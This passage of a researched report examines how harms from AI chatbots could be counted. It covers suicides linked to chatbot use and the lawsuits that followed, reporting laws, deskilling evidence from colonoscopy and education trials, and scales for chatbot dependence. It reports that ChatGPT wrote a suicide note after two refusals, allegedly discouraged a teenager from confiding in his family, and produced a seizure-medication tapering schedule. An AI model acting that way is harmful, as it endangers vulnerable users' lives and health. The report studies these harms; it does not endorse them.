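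Many cases come to light only because somebody looks at the dead person's phone or computer. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* describes the suicide of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, in February 2025. Her parents and best friend did not know how ill she was, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. Months later, the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which Rottenberg had instructed to act as a therapist named Harry. If the friend had not asked, probably nobody would have connected the death with a chatbot. Rottenberg's parents decided not to sue, and the public knows about the case largely because her mother, Laura Reiley, is a journalist who chose to tell the story.

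Other cases become public through the courts. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI, though its publisher, Focal News, is a small local outlet. The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents families and users, announced three new suits against OpenAI, only one of which was over a death. Eight state attorneys general sued the company in the same week. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the states coordinated their suits and shared lawyers and large identical passages, so the eight complaints should not be counted as eight independent pieces of evidence.

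Researchers have also asked people to come forward. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzes 185 accounts of mental harm, 95 from users and 90 from people who knew a user. Raters found descriptions consistent with delusional beliefs in 102 of them, and four of the second-hand accounts described a suicide. The accounts show what such cases can look like, but not how common they are, because they leave out anyone who never connected the harm with a chatbot, such as a family that never opened the chat history.

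The companies dispute their responsibility. After Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the company said that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, that he had looked for information about suicide elsewhere, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. His parents say it also discouraged him from confiding in his family. Both accounts could be accurate, since the quality of a chatbot's advice can vary from message to message.

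After a 16-year-old's death, OpenAI also promised longer-term measures, including helping users reach people they trust. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organizations respond to incidents, classes these measures as announced only. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced an optional feature that can alert a contact the user has chosen. The company told NPR that adoption had been good but gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how many people the feature protects.

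Courts may never decide what caused the death in many of these cases, because a settlement usually ends a lawsuit before a ruling. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, agreed to settle several suits over suicides and other harm to teenagers. If a company settles without admitting wrongdoing, AIID's editors continue to describe the wrongdoing as alleged, so a case can remain an allegation permanently.

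### What official death records could add

A US death certificate would list a death like Rottenberg's as a suicide and give the method, but the International Classification of Diseases has no code for a chatbot's involvement. CDC could search certificates for the word "chatbot", as it does for drug names, but it would find only the deaths where a coroner had written it.

The agency's National Violent Death Reporting System is more promising. For each suicide, trained state staff read the death certificate and investigation reports, record circumstances such as mental health or school problems, and write two short narratives. According to *Characterizing Online Activities Contributing to Suicide Mortality among Youth* (Ananthasubramaniam, Thulin and colleagues, 2025), the only item on the standard list of circumstances relevant to online activity is whether the person had recently disclosed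 suicidal thoughts or plans electronically.

The researchers therefore used the narratives from 29,124 suicides of people aged 10 to 24 between 2013 and 2022. About a third contained a word or phrase that might refer to online activity, such as "text" or "social media". The researchers read 645 cases closely and identified twelve types of online activity that investigators or relatives had considered relevant, then used a language model to look for these in the rest. Someone could search for chatbots in much the same way, but they would need later data, because these end in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out.

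A search of newer narratives would still miss many cases. Investigators learn about online activity mainly from relatives and from searches of the person's devices, and Rottenberg's parents knew nothing about her conversations until months after her death. By 2020 the data covered most of the country but not California, Florida, Hawaii or New York. Raine died in California, Rottenberg in New York, and Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old whose mother sued Character.AI, in Florida.

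CDC could add chatbots to the standard list of circumstances, which would at least prompt investigators to ask about them. But the system records only people who died, so it has no comparison group. About 64 percent of American teenagers use chatbots. If chatbots had no effect on suicide, and suicidal teenagers used them as much as others did, about 64 percent of teenagers who died by suicide would still have been users, so a high figure alone would not show that chatbots contribute to suicide.

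### How many suicides to expect anyway

The same problem applies worldwide, on a much larger scale. ChatGPT has about 900 million weekly users by OpenAI's count, and the world suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. Multiplying the two gives the baseline:

900,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 81,000

Even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, about 81,000 of its users would die by suicide each year, or more than 200 a day.

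This assumes that the company's figure is accurate, that it counts people rather than accounts, and that it stays the same all year. It also assumes that users die by suicide at the same rate as everyone else, which is probably wrong because users differ from the world's population in age and nationality. People in distress may also be especially likely to turn to a chatbot, which would raise the suicide rate among users even if the chatbot harmed nobody. The table shows how much the answer depends on the suicide rate.

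| Suicides per 100,000 users a year without any effect | Expected suicides | Extra deaths if ChatGPT raised the risk by 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 54,000 | 540 |
| 9 | 81,000 | 810 |
| 14 | 126,000 | 1,260 |

The sixteen suicides publicly linked to chatbots took place over more than three years and involved several companies' products. They equal about 0.02 percent of the suicides expected among ChatGPT users in a single year. Hardly anyone has examined the chat histories of the other users who died, so this low figure does not show that chatbots are safe, but a user's suicide alone is not evidence against the product either.

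If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1 percent, hundreds more people would die each year, but the increase would be invisible in national statistics because nobody knows the baseline anywhere near that precisely. This is another case of a common exposure with a small effect. If ChatGPT instead lowered the risk by 1 percent, perhaps because some people found help or company at a bad moment, it would prevent about 810 deaths a year.

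Trends in suicide rates are not much help either. Ananthasubramaniam and colleagues note that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 24 rose from 6.8 per 100,000 in 2007 to 11.0 in 2021. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so the rise must have had other causes, which could still be affecting the rate.

Someone's use of a chatbot shortly before dying is weak evidence that the chatbot contributed to the death. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who is suing OpenAI over her daughter's death. If half of ChatGPT's weekly users open it on any given day, about 40,000 people a year would use it on the day they died by suicide, even if it made no difference to any of them. What the person wrote and how the chatbot replied matter far more.

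### What a chat log can show

A chat log is an unusually detailed record of exposure. It can show what a user asked, what the chatbot answered and how the conversation changed over several months. By comparison, Selikoff and colleagues knew that the New York insulators had worked with asbestos, but not how much each man had breathed in.

Lawsuits have made some chat logs public, so researchers can compare them. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) examines ChatGPT's conversations with Raine and with Zane Shamblin, another young man who died by suicide, and quotations from other cases. It describes recurring patterns, including the chatbot assuring users that it cares about them, is present and is listening. The article explicitly does not address whether ChatGPT caused the deaths.

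A log can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Reiley believes that without ChatGPT, her daughter would probably have told her friend, her therapist or her parents more, and might still be alive. This is plausible, particularly since Rottenberg hid her suicidal thoughts from everyone else. But the log also shows ChatGPT advising her to seek professional help and giving her a crisis line number. It twice refused to write a suicide note, then wrote one the third time she asked.

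A death is easier to attribute to a chatbot when the chatbot contributed something specific. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports on a woman whose parents say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her seizure medication. If the log shows that she followed the schedule and then died of a seizure, the link is fairly direct, because she would have been unlikely to arrive at the same plan alone. Her death would then resemble mesothelioma, which can usually be traced to asbestos, whereas most suicides are more like lung cancer, which has many possible causes.

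Adding up the clearest cases would not give the total number of deaths. Families find logs for only some of the people who died, and lawyers have good reason to choose the most shocking cases. If a chatbot talks someone out of suicide, there is no death to investigate and probably nobody reads the log. Estimating the total would require logs from a representative sample of users who died and from similar users who did not, and chatbot companies hold most of those logs.

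### What companies will have to report

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps. Allmendinger and colleagues cite evidence that fewer American miners were injured once mining companies had to include safety records in their financial reports. Unlike the mine disclosure rule, however, the new AI laws mostly require something other than reports of harm.

Most state chatbot laws that require companies to detect suicidal users also require them to report on it. *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson's article for the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, explains that companies typically have to report, to a state agency or on their websites, how many times they referred users to crisis services. California's 2025 companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires this kind of reporting.

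A referral count doesn't measure harm, because it will rise not only if more users are in distress but also if the product gains users or gets better at detecting distress, much as Kentucky's gabapentin figures rose with routine testing. The company's total also leaves out conversations in which the chatbot misses distress, which can happen when the signs are less explicit. In a test Hanson describes, a user mentioned wondering about death lately, and the chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

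The count of referrals can even make a failure look like a success. ChatGPT recommended the crisis line to Rottenberg, so a report of this kind would have counted her among the users the company had referred to help. By OpenAI's account, Raine alone might have added more than 100 referrals, and the total would not show that either of them had died.

Two other state laws cover the developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues explain that both require developers to report only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system, and that neither requires the reports to be public. Developers probably would not have to report a thousand separate suicides over several years, even if a chatbot had contributed to all of them, because no single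 death would count as catastrophic harm.

The European Union's AI Act imposes wider reporting duties, some of which have yet to take effect. Companies must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to national authorities, and serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish these reports, and that the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

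California's newer chatbot law, named for Raine, requires an incident reporting system. Depending on how officials design it, the system could record individual cases that a total of referrals would not show.

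## Weakened judgment and lost skill

Incident reports are of little use for recording a doctor who has become slightly worse at finding polyps or a student who never properly learned algebra. Researchers have to test people to find losses like these.

The usual word is *deskilling*, the loss of a person's own ability after a machine takes over the task. But people who warn about it often run together three different claims:

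- Experts who get used to an AI tool do worse when they have to work without it.
- Beginners who learn with the tool never pick up the skill.
- People accept wrong answers from the tool that they would not have reached on their own.

These claims need different evidence. Only someone who once had a skill can lose it, so a study of experts should compare the same people before and after they started using AI. A study of beginners should compare them with similar beginners who learned without it. To study whether people accept wrong answers, researchers can give them a chatbot set up to answer some questions incorrectly.

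### Doctors who find fewer polyps

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Some growths in the bowel, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and removing them prevents it. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma.

In late 2021, four Polish centers began using software that marks suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared these unassisted colonoscopies with those from the three months before the software arrived. The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795 patients) to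 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had been practicing for nearly 28 years on average, so they weren't still learning. The drop also remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

But the centers also got busier over the same period. Poland suspended its national screening program in January 2022, and the centers used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Doctors in a hurry might well find fewer adenomas, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, while the rate for the fourteen men fell only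 from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Rates fell most at the two centers where they had been highest, as would be expected if chance had made those earlier rates unusually high.

Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured how often doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

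| Colonoscopies with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors barely changed. The inexperienced ones found more with AI and seemed to keep some of the gain, but that gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each colonoscopy. The three inexperienced doctors with the lowest rates at the start did few colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

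*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), by Taishi Okumura and colleagues, is closer to the Polish study in design. A Japanese hospital put AI in half its colonoscopy rooms, and the researchers compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. But doctors could have improved for other reasons in that time, which could have hidden a modest loss.

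The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were using AI on other days of the same week, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. In that case the Polish doctors could probably still recognize an adenoma but were looking less carefully on the days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was helping them. The studies' different measures may also matter, because a doctor who started missing only the smallest adenomas would do worse in the Polish study and about the same in the Norwegian one.

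It makes little difference to a patient whether the doctor has lost a skill or stopped concentrating, but inattention is probably much easier to reverse.

All of this concerns one procedure. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study.

### Students and programmers who learn less

The evidence that beginners learn less is stronger, because researchers have randomly assigned people to use AI or work without it. The largest of the well-known trials is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), in which Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The students practiced mathematics in four sessions and then took an exam on the same material without any help. One group practiced with only their notes and textbooks, another with an ordinary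 chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third with a version that, instead of answers, gave hints their teachers had helped prepare.

| Compared with students who had no AI | Score in practice | Score in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% higher | About the same |

Students with the ordinary chatbot seem to have used it to finish the exercises without learning from them. They did not realize they had learned less, so asking them in a survey whether AI was harming their education would probably not have revealed the effect. The hints removed the harm, which suggests that the tool's design matters more than whether students use AI.

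The trial took place in one school and covered a small part of a year's mathematics. GPT-4 also got about half of the practice problems wrong. Current models would get nearly all of them right. It is hard to say which way that would change the result, because students would no longer learn wrong methods from the chatbot but would have even less reason to check its work.

Adults can have the same problem. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, describes a trial at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. Fifty-two programmers, most of them early in their careers, worked on a task using a software library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, without AI, the half with the assistant averaged 50 percent and the other half 67 percent. This gap of 17 percentage points is about a quarter of the higher score, so it is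 larger than the 17 percent difference in the Turkish exam. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, too small a difference to rule out chance.

Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations scored better on the quiz than those who had it write the code. This fits the Turkish result but is weaker evidence, because the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and keener learners may have been more likely to ask for explanations. The quiz came straight after the task, so we don't know whether the gap would have lasted. Someone who needed the library for a job might have learned it within a week.

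The best-known study in this area probably shows the least about lost ability. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 54 people write short essays while caps recorded the electrical activity in their brains. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no help. The ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions as they wrote. After the first essay, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from it, compared with 2 of the 18 people who had no help.

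People who hand over part of a task can be expected to show less brain activity during it and to remember less of the result, so neither finding shows that they have become worse at writing. A later session came closest to showing this. People who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and still showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had been writing unaided. But only 18 people took part, split between those giving up ChatGPT and those trying it for the first time. The former ChatGPT users were also writing unaided for the first time in the study, while the comparison group had practiced. The researchers did not test whether participants' reasoning had changed outside the laboratory.

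### Accepting a wrong answer

People can make worse decisions by trusting a chatbot that is wrong, even if they have lost no skill. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania tested this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026). They gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example of such a puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set up to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others.

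In the first experiment, people with the chatbot scored about 25 percentage points higher than people without it when the chatbot was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender".

The same figures show why the harm is hard to count. If they held in general, using the chatbot would raise people's average score unless it was wrong more than about 62 percent of the time. Nobody would use a chatbot that bad, so most users would be better off overall, and the higher average would hide the people the chatbot misled. The puzzles are also unusual, since the researchers chose them because people get them wrong. The participants had little to lose by trusting the chatbot, whereas a person deciding whether to stop taking a medicine might check its answer more carefully.

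These results describe what people do while using the chatbot, so they can't show that anyone's judgment is worse the next day.

### From missed polyps to deaths

Colonoscopy is unusual because researchers can estimate how many people would die if doctors' skill declined. The estimate relies on *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, a 2014 study by Corley, Jensen and colleagues of 136 doctors at a large Californian health care organization. It compared each doctor's adenoma detection rate with what happened to their patients, using cancer registries and death records. For each additional percentage point in a doctor's rate, patients were 5 percent less likely to die of a bowel cancer that appeared after the colonoscopy (uncertainty range 3 to 6 percent).

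A drop of 6 points reverses this six times over:

(1 / 0.95)⁶ ≈ 1.36

The implied risk of a fatal cancer is therefore about 36 percent higher, or 20 to 45 percent higher across the range that Corley and colleagues give.

Converting this into deaths requires a baseline rate. The Californian patients had 147 such deaths in 927,523 person-years (one person followed for one year is one person-year), or about 16 deaths for every 10,000 patients over ten years. A 36 percent increase would add nearly 6. If doctors who had become used to AI did a million colonoscopies without it, there would be about 570 more statistical deaths from bowel cancer among those patients over the next ten years.

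The number looks precise, but it depends on all of these assumptions:

- AI caused the whole drop in Poland, and the extra patients from the waiting lists caused none of it.
- The drop lasts. The doctors in Norway suggest that it might not, at least once they stop using AI altogether.
- Finding more adenomas is what prevents the deaths. Corley and colleagues point out that doctors who find fewer may also remove them less completely, and using AI would not necessarily make that worse.
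- A doctor whose rate falls from 28 to 22 percent becomes as risky as one whose rate was 22 percent all along.
- The adenomas that doctors miss because of AI are as dangerous as the ones that less skilled doctors miss.
- Each point matters equally, whether the doctor starts at 20 percent or 50.
- The two studies are comparable, although the Californian detection rates came from routine screening of people aged 50 or over and the Polish ones from diagnostic colonoscopies on patients of all adult ages.
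- Patients elsewhere die of bowel cancer as often as the Californian ones did, and at a steady rate for ten years. Half of the Californian patients had been followed for less than three years.
- No later colonoscopy catches what the first one missed.
- The doctors really do work without AI. If the software were always on, their unaided skill would matter only when it failed.

The assumption about the danger of the missed adenomas is especially doubtful. In Poland, doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before AI was introduced and 0.063 afterwards. Advanced adenomas are the ones most likely to become cancer, so the doctors may have mainly missed small growths that would never have hurt anyone. But the study was too small to settle this, since its uncertainty range allows for a rise or fall of nearly half in the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy.

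Some evidence also suggests that percentage points of detection don't all matter equally. Pilonis, Spychalski and colleagues (2024), in *Adenoma Detection Rates by Physicians and Subsequent Colorectal Cancer Risk*, followed 485,615 people in the Polish screening program. When doctors with detection rates below 26 percent improved, their patients had fewer cancers than those of similar doctors who did not improve. Among doctors already above 26 percent, improving made no clear difference. If that threshold also applies to deaths, only the part of the drop between 26 and 22.4 percent would do harm.

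Another estimate comes from the benefits of AI. The *AGA Living Clinical Practice Guideline on Computer-Aided Detection–Assisted Colonoscopy* (2025), from the American Gastroenterological Association, estimates that the software raises detection by 8 percentage points and that this would prevent 2 deaths from bowel cancer per 10,000 people. Healio (2025) reports that the estimate covers ten years and that the guideline panel thought the true benefit might be trivial or zero. If each point lost does as much harm as each point gained does good, a 6-point loss would cause 1.5 deaths per 10,000 people over ten years.

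| How the estimate is made | Extra deaths per 10,000 patients over ten years |
|---|---|
| Californian link and death rate, whole drop counted | 5.7 |
| Californian link, but only the drop below 26% counted, with the death rate from Polish screening | 2.0 |
| AGA panel's estimate of the benefit of AI, reversed | 1.5 |
| Doctors miss only harmless adenomas, or AI did not cause the drop | 0 |

The highest figure is nearly four times the lowest nonzero one, though all of them start from the same drop in detection. I put more weight on the lower figures, mainly because there is no sign that doctors found fewer advanced adenomas.

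A real loss of skill would also take years to show up in death records. GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* describes a Dutch study of more than 420,000 colonoscopies. Among patients with at least eight years of follow-up, about half of the cancers found after a colonoscopy appeared more than five years later. Patients whose doctors had lower detection rates were still at higher risk after four years, which suggests that some of these late cancers grew from polyps their doctors had missed. Many of the cancers caused by a lapse in early 2022 would therefore not appear until 2027 or later. Harm from asbestos also took years to appear, but with colonoscopies researchers can track the detection rate in the meantime.

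### Why essays and everyday advice are different

This calculation is possible because of records that doctors and hospitals kept before they had AI. The case definition is strict because a pathologist examines the growth under a microscope to decide whether it is an adenoma. Doctors do the same task thousands of times, so a change of a few percentage points is visible. The centers knew which colonoscopies had used AI and had a baseline from the months before. Above all, Corley and colleagues had already linked the detection rate to deaths, using data on doctors whose rates ranged from 7 to 53 percent.

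Essay writing has almost none of this. Two teachers can disagree about whether an essay is well argued, and no laboratory test can settle the disagreement. Teachers have also changed their assignments because students have chatbots, so essays from 2021 and 2026 may not be comparable. Even if researchers could show that unaided essays had become one grade worse, they would have no equivalent of the Californian study for estimating the resulting harm. A person who argues badly might earn less or fall for a fraud, but both have many other causes.

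Loss of skill in school mathematics can be partly measured. Many countries set similar exams every year and don't allow chatbots in the room, so a large decline in unaided ability should show up in the results. But the results wouldn't show whether chatbots had caused the decline, and there is no established figure for how much later harm results from lost marks.

Weakened judgment is hardest to measure when people use AI for everyday advice. Someone might ask a chatbot about a rent dispute one day and a rash another. The tasks are unrelated, and often nobody finds out what the right answer was. If the advice is bad, the person may lose a deposit or see a doctor too late. These losses would appear in separate records, if at all, and neither record would show that the person used to judge such things better. A researcher could test people on a fixed set of practical decisions, but would then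 have to show that the test predicts how they manage their own lives.

### What AI finds

Any death toll from lost skill would be misleading if it left out the people the same software helped. In colonoscopy, the AGA panel estimates a gain of 8 points when AI is on, and the Polish study suggests a loss of 6 points when it is off. If both are right and every point is worth the same, a doctor would find more adenomas overall by using AI in more than about 43 percent of colonoscopies. The Polish centers used it in 53 percent of theirs after it arrived. Counting only the unassisted colonoscopies would show harm even where patients as a group were better off.

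But AI does not seem to have improved detection overall at the Polish centers. With AI on, their doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is better than the 22.4 percent on days without it but no better than the 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. The trials that made AI look useful compare colonoscopies with and without it, often by the same doctors over the same months. Budzyń and colleagues conclude that if using AI makes doctors less careful when they work without it, these trials overstate its benefit, because detection in the comparison group gets worse.

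The gains may also save fewer lives than the detection rates suggest. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of the technology, notes that many of the extra adenomas are tiny and that no randomized trial has yet shown fewer bowel cancers or deaths. The AGA panel also expected the software to lead to 635 more follow-up colonoscopies per 10,000 people, and made no recommendation for or against using it.

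The evidence of benefit is better for breast cancer. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and highlighted anything suspicious. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

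| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found in the two years after screening | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, with almost no difference in false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI also cut their reading workload by 44 percent, so the same number of radiologists could screen more women.

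It is less clear how many lives this will save. If the 76 extra cancers found at screening would all have come to light within two years anyway, there should have been about 76 fewer cancers in that period, but there were only 11 fewer. ecancer presents this as a 12 percent reduction, but the uncertainty range runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the difference could be due to chance. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have appeared later, when they were harder to treat. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause trouble, in which case those women had treatment they did not need. Researchers would have to follow the women for much longer to show whether fewer of them die.

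The concern about comparison groups could apply to this trial too. If the same radiologists read mammograms for both groups, and using AI made them less careful when reading without it, the trial would overstate AI's benefit. But two radiologists read every mammogram in the standard group, which should have limited the effect of one of them missing something.

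## Emotional dependence on chatbots

A doctor who suspects that a patient is addicted to opioids can check eleven criteria in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), including craving, withdrawal and failed attempts to cut down. A patient who meets at least two within a year generally qualifies for a diagnosis of opioid use disorder. The diagnosis has a code, F11 in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10), so a health agency can count the patients who have it. If a patient can't get through the day without talking to a chatbot, the doctor has no agreed criteria and no code. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, points out that neither the DSM nor ICD-11, the newest revision of the ICD, recognizes a disorder of chatbot use.

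The CDC can count overdose deaths without diagnosing addiction, because it counts every fatal overdose whether or not the person was addicted. Emotional dependence on chatbots rarely kills, so counting it means counting living people, and that requires a rule for telling dependence from fondness or habit.

### Gaming disorder as a precedent

Video games recently went through this process. The American Psychiatric Association listed internet gaming disorder as a provisional diagnosis in 2013, and the World Health Organization (WHO) formally classified gaming disorder in 2019 (Musetti, Floros and colleagues, 2025, *Gaming disorder in the ICD-11*). WHO first consulted experts for four years, according to *Sharpening the focus on gaming disorder*.

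Under ICD-11, people with gaming disorder have lost control over their gaming, put it ahead of other interests and carry on despite the harm. WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the pattern must significantly impair the person's life and would normally have lasted at least twelve months, so playing a lot is not enough. With a shared definition like this, clinics in different countries can in principle count the same thing. WHO also notes that treatment programs for such patients existed in many parts of the world before the disorder had an official name.

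Many researchers objected. In *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder proposal*, Aarseth, Bean and colleagues (2017) agreed that problem gaming deserved attention but doubted that it was a new disorder. They argued that the research was poor, that the criteria relied too heavily on those for drugs and gambling, and that experts disagreed about the symptoms. They expected the diagnosis to stigmatize millions of children who play games as part of a healthy life. They also warned that researchers would try to confirm the disorder instead of finding out where normal play ends. That could mislead anyone relying on the count, because an official category will produce annual figures whether or not it marks a real boundary.

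De Ternay, Simon and colleagues (2026), in *Estimated prevalence of gaming disorder based on ICD-11 and DSM-5 frameworks*, show that the case definition strongly affects who is counted as having the disorder. They applied both sets of criteria to 2,620 young men surveyed at a Swiss army recruitment center. The DSM-5 requires five of nine symptoms, which include playing to relieve a bad mood and lying about time spent gaming, while ICD-11 requires all three of its own. By the DSM-5 criteria 95 men (3.8 percent) had the disorder, and by the ICD-11 criteria 63 (2.5 percent) did. Only 30 men met both definitions, fewer than a quarter of the 128 who met at least one. The two rates are close enough that a reader who saw only those could easily assume they described mostly the same men.

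These were short questionnaires rather than clinical interviews, and de Ternay and colleagues cite evidence that the two definitions agree much better for people who seek treatment. A diagnosis therefore probably helps most with counting severe cases. Counts of milder cases can vary widely. *Prevalence and Correlates of (Internet) Gaming Disorder among Young Adults in Singapore* cites a review of 53 studies whose estimates ranged from 0.16 to 21.76 percent.

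### Questionnaires for AI dependence

Researchers are already trying to measure dependence on AI, although there is no diagnosis for it. Vasiliu identified at least seven questionnaires, in which people usually rate how much they agree with statements. One five-item scale, used in *AI Dependence and Self-Reported Creativity Among Chinese College Students*, includes the statement "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence."

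Some studies have found high rates of AI dependence. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which dependence rose from 17 to 24 percent over a semester, and a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe in which 33 percent showed addictive patterns of use. These figures would make AI dependence far more common than gaming disorder is by most estimates, after only a few years of widespread AI use.

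To validate a dependence scale, developers typically check that people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others, and that the same pattern appears in a second group. *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports these checks for a 20-item scale with Chinese college students. Researchers developing a scale for problematic ChatGPT use also tested whether Taiwanese adults scored about the same when they took it again. Such checks show that a scale measures something consistently, but not that people with high scores are unwell. To show that, researchers would have to compare scores with clinical interviews or follow people over time, and Vasiliu describes the current evidence as lacking clinical correlates.

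*Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* uses an eight-item scale with no clinical cut-off, so it gives each student a score but can't be used to count how many are dependent. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* used the same scale and explicitly interpreted scores as a degree of reliance, not as evidence of addiction.

A more basic problem is that the scales often measure something other than what researchers intend. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies, more than half of them on college or university students. Many researchers adapted items from scales for addiction to social media, smartphones or computers, and one team borrowed seven from a scale for fast food. Six of the studies set out to examine emotional dependence. Dagnino and colleagues read the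 items and judged that four of these six measured compulsive use and only one measured emotional dependence. They could not place the last in a single category.

One scale in the review combines "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" with a statement about always preferring ChatGPT for finding information. A lonely student and a busy one could get similar scores for different reasons. The busy student's score might also rise when the chatbot gets better at finding information, even if the student isn't emotionally attached to it. The 22-item scale in *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* scores emotional dependence separately from delegating work.

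Borrowed items can also make the argument circular. If researchers take their questions from a smartphone addiction scale, the answers will tend to look like addiction, and Vasiliu warns that such answers are little help in deciding whether chatbot addiction is a distinct condition. Vasiliu tentatively proposes looking for four features instead: loss of control, impaired functioning, reliance on the chatbot to manage emotions, and continued use despite knowing the harm. These features are closer to a case definition, but they still need testing.

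The problem may be real even though the scales are weak. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites interview studies in which teenagers and young adults described losing sleep, withdrawing from other people and failing to cut down their use. Such studies can show that these experiences happen, but not how often.

### The four-week trial

Experiments can measure how people change without needing to diagnose them. In the largest one discussed here, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*).

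The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each pairing one of three versions of the chatbot with one of three kinds of conversation. The chatbot communicated by text, in a neutral voice or in a more expressive, emotionally engaging voice. Participants talked about whatever they liked, about an assigned personal topic such as what they were grateful for, or about an assigned impersonal topic such as how history shaped technology. The researchers then used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

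| Finding | Did random assignment create the comparison? |
|---|---|
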